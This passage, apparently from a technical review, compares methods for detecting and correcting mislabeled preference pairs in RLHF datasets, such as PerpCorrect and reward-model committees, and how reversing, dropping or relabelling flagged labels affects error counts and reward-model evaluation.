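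The researchers tested detection on 10,000 comparisons of film-review text. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and they kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The table shows the results after they reversed 40% of the labels at random. The recall column can be calculated from the other two.

| γ | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
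| 2 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

At the default setting, nearly all the labels the method flagged were corrupted, but it missed almost half of the corrupted labels. It found many more with a higher γ, though a team wouldn't know which value to choose without some idea of the true flip rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues also report near-perfect detection on Golden HH (or HH_Golden), but GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses in that dataset, and its style may make them easy to identify.

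On Anthropic's original data, the method estimated a flip rate of about 25%. Removing the flagged pairs improved the final language model for every training method tested, but the paper doesn't report the flags' precision. The researchers read some of the removed pairs and often found a harmful request that both responses had answered. If neither response is acceptable, the pair may be close to a tie rather than mislabeled.

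#### PerpCorrect

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, score each label by the perplexity of its two responses. Their method, PerpCorrect, first trains a language model on about 50 clean preference pairs. It then calculates

PPLDiff = log perplexity(prompt + recorded winner) − log perplexity(prompt + recorded loser)

A high value means that the model rates the recorded winner as less natural than the loser, so the label is suspect. PerpCorrect fits two bell curves to these values, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and reverses the labels whose values are above the point where the curves cross. To separate the curves further, it retrains the model several times on the clearest labels, with the most clearly wrong ones reversed, and recalculates the values each time.

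The final test in the paper's pseudocode keeps labels above the threshold and reverses those below it. This contradicts the paper's definition, and most of the labels it reversed would be correct. Anyone implementing the method should therefore check the direction of this test.

Kong and colleagues measure the accuracy of the final model rather than the precision or recall of the flags. On Golden HH with 40% of labels reversed, PerpCorrect raised the accuracy of DPO from 53.15% to 94.92%. On OASST1, a more varied set of conversations, accuracy rose from 52.42% to 68.49% with a smaller model. In a separate test on Golden HH, using 50 clean pairs instead of 10 raised accuracy from 81.40% to 95.43%. The correction step doubled the total running time, from about 12 hours to 24.

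#### Two reward models that check each other

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues therefore train two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. Training also moves from pairs with large reward margins to pairs with small ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

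This method, collaborative reward modelling, needs an estimate of the flip rate to decide how many labels to leave out. With 40% of labels reversed at random, it raised average accuracy from 63.40% to 68.23%. For models trained on HH-RLHF, most of the gain was on RewardBench, where accuracy rose by 9.94 points. Accuracy on HH-RLHF's own test pairs rose by only 1.13 points, perhaps partly because those labels contain errors too.

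Zhang and colleagues plot the losses of clean and reversed labels and find the two groups further apart than in ordinary training. They don't use this gap to flag individual labels, but a team could do so by recording how often each model leaves a label out. Two models trained on the same data can still learn the same bias, such as a preference for long answers, and would then make the same mistakes about which labels to leave out.

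#### Committees of reward models

In the earlier *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each training pair, they averaged the ten models' reward differences between the recorded winner and loser. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs.

They then compared the labels on held-out pairs with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the 500 labels that the committee supported most strongly, 54.4% of labels with an average difference near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 that the committee contradicted most strongly. The average difference clearly separates labels that GPT-4 agrees with from those it disagrees with, but GPT-4 may share some of the committee's preferences.

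Yeh and colleagues instead used eight existing reward models that score well on RewardBench. Because these models were trained mainly on other data, they are less likely to have memorised errors in HH-RLHF. All eight disagreed with 7.11% of the labels, and between one and three agreed with another 18.66%. In one of the unanimous cases, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The response labelled as preferred suggested asking the dog, while the rejected response suggested a bed and toys.

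Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so rejection by all eight models may be only as strong evidence against a label as rejection by two or three independent ones. If the eight models' errors were independent and each model rejected 30% of correct labels, they would unanimously reject fewer than 1 in 10,000 correct labels.

The more models agreed with a recorded label, the more often the annotators who reviewed the sample agreed with it too. Among the labels that all the models and most of the annotators rejected, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to rater mistakes. Among the pairs where the annotators disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed only 2% to mistakes and 94% to subjective questions or different standards. This is good evidence that pairs that divide annotators need to be treated differently from pairs whose labels the models and most annotators reject.

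These findings led to an automatic method called source-aware cleaning, which targets the main causes of unreliable labels. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a language model trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original data 77% of the time. This result measures the effect of the whole cleaning procedure, not the accuracy of individual flags.

#### How they compare with a neighbour vote

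| Detector | Reason for suspicion | Data needed besides the labels | Reported detection result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | Similar pairs have the opposite label | An embedding, and trusted pairs to test it | 41.5% of reviewed flags right on toxicity labels |
| Hölder-DPO | A robustly trained model gives the label a low probability | None | 93% precision and about 55% recall with 40% random flips |
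| PerpCorrect | The recorded winner has the higher perplexity | About 50 clean pairs | None |
| Collaborative reward modelling | The other reward model finds the label improbable | An estimate of the flip rate | Plots only |
| Ten models trained on the same labels | The average reward difference is negative | None | GPT-4 rejected 83.6% of the 500 most suspicious labels |
| Eight models trained elsewhere | Few or none of the models agree | Existing reward models | Annotators agreed less with the labels that fewer models supported |

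These results don't show which detector is best, because the tests used different data and different standards of correctness. A team can compare several detectors by running them on the same planted errors and review sample. A neighbour vote is easier to inspect, since a reviewer can read the ten comparisons that contradicted a label. A committee trained on other raters' labels can sometimes find mistakes that a whole neighbourhood shares.

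Hölder-DPO and both committees cast doubt on roughly 25% of Anthropic's labels, but their agreement doesn't show that 25% of the labels are wrong. All three methods measure conflict between labels and models, and Gao and colleagues' simulation suggests that close comparisons alone could produce about that much conflict.

### Reversing, dropping or relabelling

In the earlier example, the dataset has 10,000 pairs with 1,000 flipped labels, and the detector flags 1,000 labels. At 70% precision, 700 flags are right, 300 are wrong, and the detector misses 300 flipped labels. At 40% precision, 400 flags are right, 600 are wrong, and the detector misses 600 flipped labels.

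| Action on the flagged labels | Errors left at 70% precision | Errors left at 40% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Reverse them all | 600 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 10,000 |
| Drop them all | 300 of 9,000 | 600 of 9,000 |
| Relabel them with 90% accuracy | 400 of 10,000 | 700 of 10,000 |

Reversal corrects every right flag and spoils every wrong one. With E errors, F flags and precision P, the number of errors afterwards is

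E − PF + (1 − P)F = E + F(1 − 2P)

This is lower than E only if P is above 50%. The rule applies to each label as well as to the average. Suppose half of the 1,000 flags are right 95% of the time and the other half 45%. Precision averages 70%, so reversing all the flagged labels leaves 600 errors, while reversing only the first half leaves 550. PerpCorrect follows this rule automatically if its fitted curves are accurate, because they cross where a label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

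Dropping labels tolerates lower precision, since it reduces the share of errors as long as precision is above the original error rate, which is 10% here. But it also discards 300 correct labels at 70% precision and 600 at 40%, and many of those labels may come from the same group of raters or the same unusual topic.

Relabelling keeps every comparison, and it beats reversal whenever the new labels are more accurate than the flags. It requires 1,000 new judgements in this example. A majority vote of three independent reviewers would raise the new labels' accuracy from 90% to 97.2% and leave 328 errors, but it would require 3,000 judgements. Reviewers are likely to be less accurate on flagged pairs than on average, because many of these pairs are close. If they share the original raters' bias, they may repeat the error.

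None of these actions suits a label that reports a considered minority preference. If several people have judged a pair, the team can keep their disagreement as a soft label, a target probability q between 0 and 1. With s as the reward difference between the first and second response, the loss becomes

−q log σ(s) − (1 − q) log σ(−s)

The loss is smallest when the reward difference s equals log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the fraction of raters who prefer the first response. If three of four raters prefer it, q is 0.75 and the best s is about 1.1. Training on the four labels separately has the same effect on average, so the team can also keep all four.

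If a contested pair has only one label, keeping that label is usually safer than replacing it with a soft label estimated from neighbouring pairs, whose annotators may have different preferences. Setting the target to 0.5 trains the reward model to treat the two responses as equally good, whereas a dropped pair contributes no training signal.

Wang and colleagues had already tried both reversal and softer labels in 2024. They split the training data into ten equal parts by committee score and trained a reward model on each part. The models trained on the two lowest-scoring parts did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing all the labels in those parts made the models much better.

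This result suggested that reversal could recover useful information from bad labels, but it doesn't establish that most of the reversed labels were wrong. After reversal, nearly every label in those parts matched the committee's prediction, so a model trained on them would learn to reproduce the committee's predictions, which were already better than chance.

They also softened labels by giving the recorded loser a small probability of being the true winner. With a probability of 0.1, the reward difference that minimizes the loss on any pair is at most log 9, or about 2.2, so one wrong label can't push the rewards arbitrarily far apart. Softening limits the damage without identifying any errors, but it also makes the model less confident about labels that are clearly right.

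### Checking the retrained reward model

After acting on the flags, a team will usually retrain the reward model and compare its accuracy with the old model's, but accuracy responds only weakly to label errors. Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after reversing a random 0 to 50% of the labels. With DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model, accuracy on the test pairs fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%.

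The reward margin, the average reward difference between the recorded winner and loser on the test pairs, fell much faster. According to a fitted curve, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

The two measures behave differently because random flips make a preference look weaker before they change its direction. If the first response should win 95% of the time and 16% of labels are reversed, it wins 81% of the recorded comparisons. The best-fitting reward difference drops by about half, from 2.94 to 1.42, but the first response still has the higher reward. When the reward difference is very small, 25% of labels must be reversed to halve it. Gemma-2-2B kept half its margin at flip rates above 25%, so the calculation doesn't describe its training exactly.

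A model's choices can also change a lot while its accuracy stays stable. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa chose a different winner on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely moved because corrections of old mistakes offset most of the new ones.

Wu also reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins did far less damage. The test is extreme, since raters choosing at random on close pairs would get only about half of them wrong. It still suggests that errors on close pairs, which are the hardest to detect, could be among the most harmful.

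A larger margin after cleaning doesn't prove that the cleaning worked, because deleting correct minority labels usually increases the margin too. Accuracy can also mislead if the team cleans the test set with the same detector, because that removes the labels the new model would have predicted wrongly.

The reward model's own scores can't settle the question either. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then used the model trained on the original labels to judge the picks. When half the training labels were reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A team should therefore compare the old and new reward models on trusted pairs not used to train or tune the detector, and report the results for each group separately.
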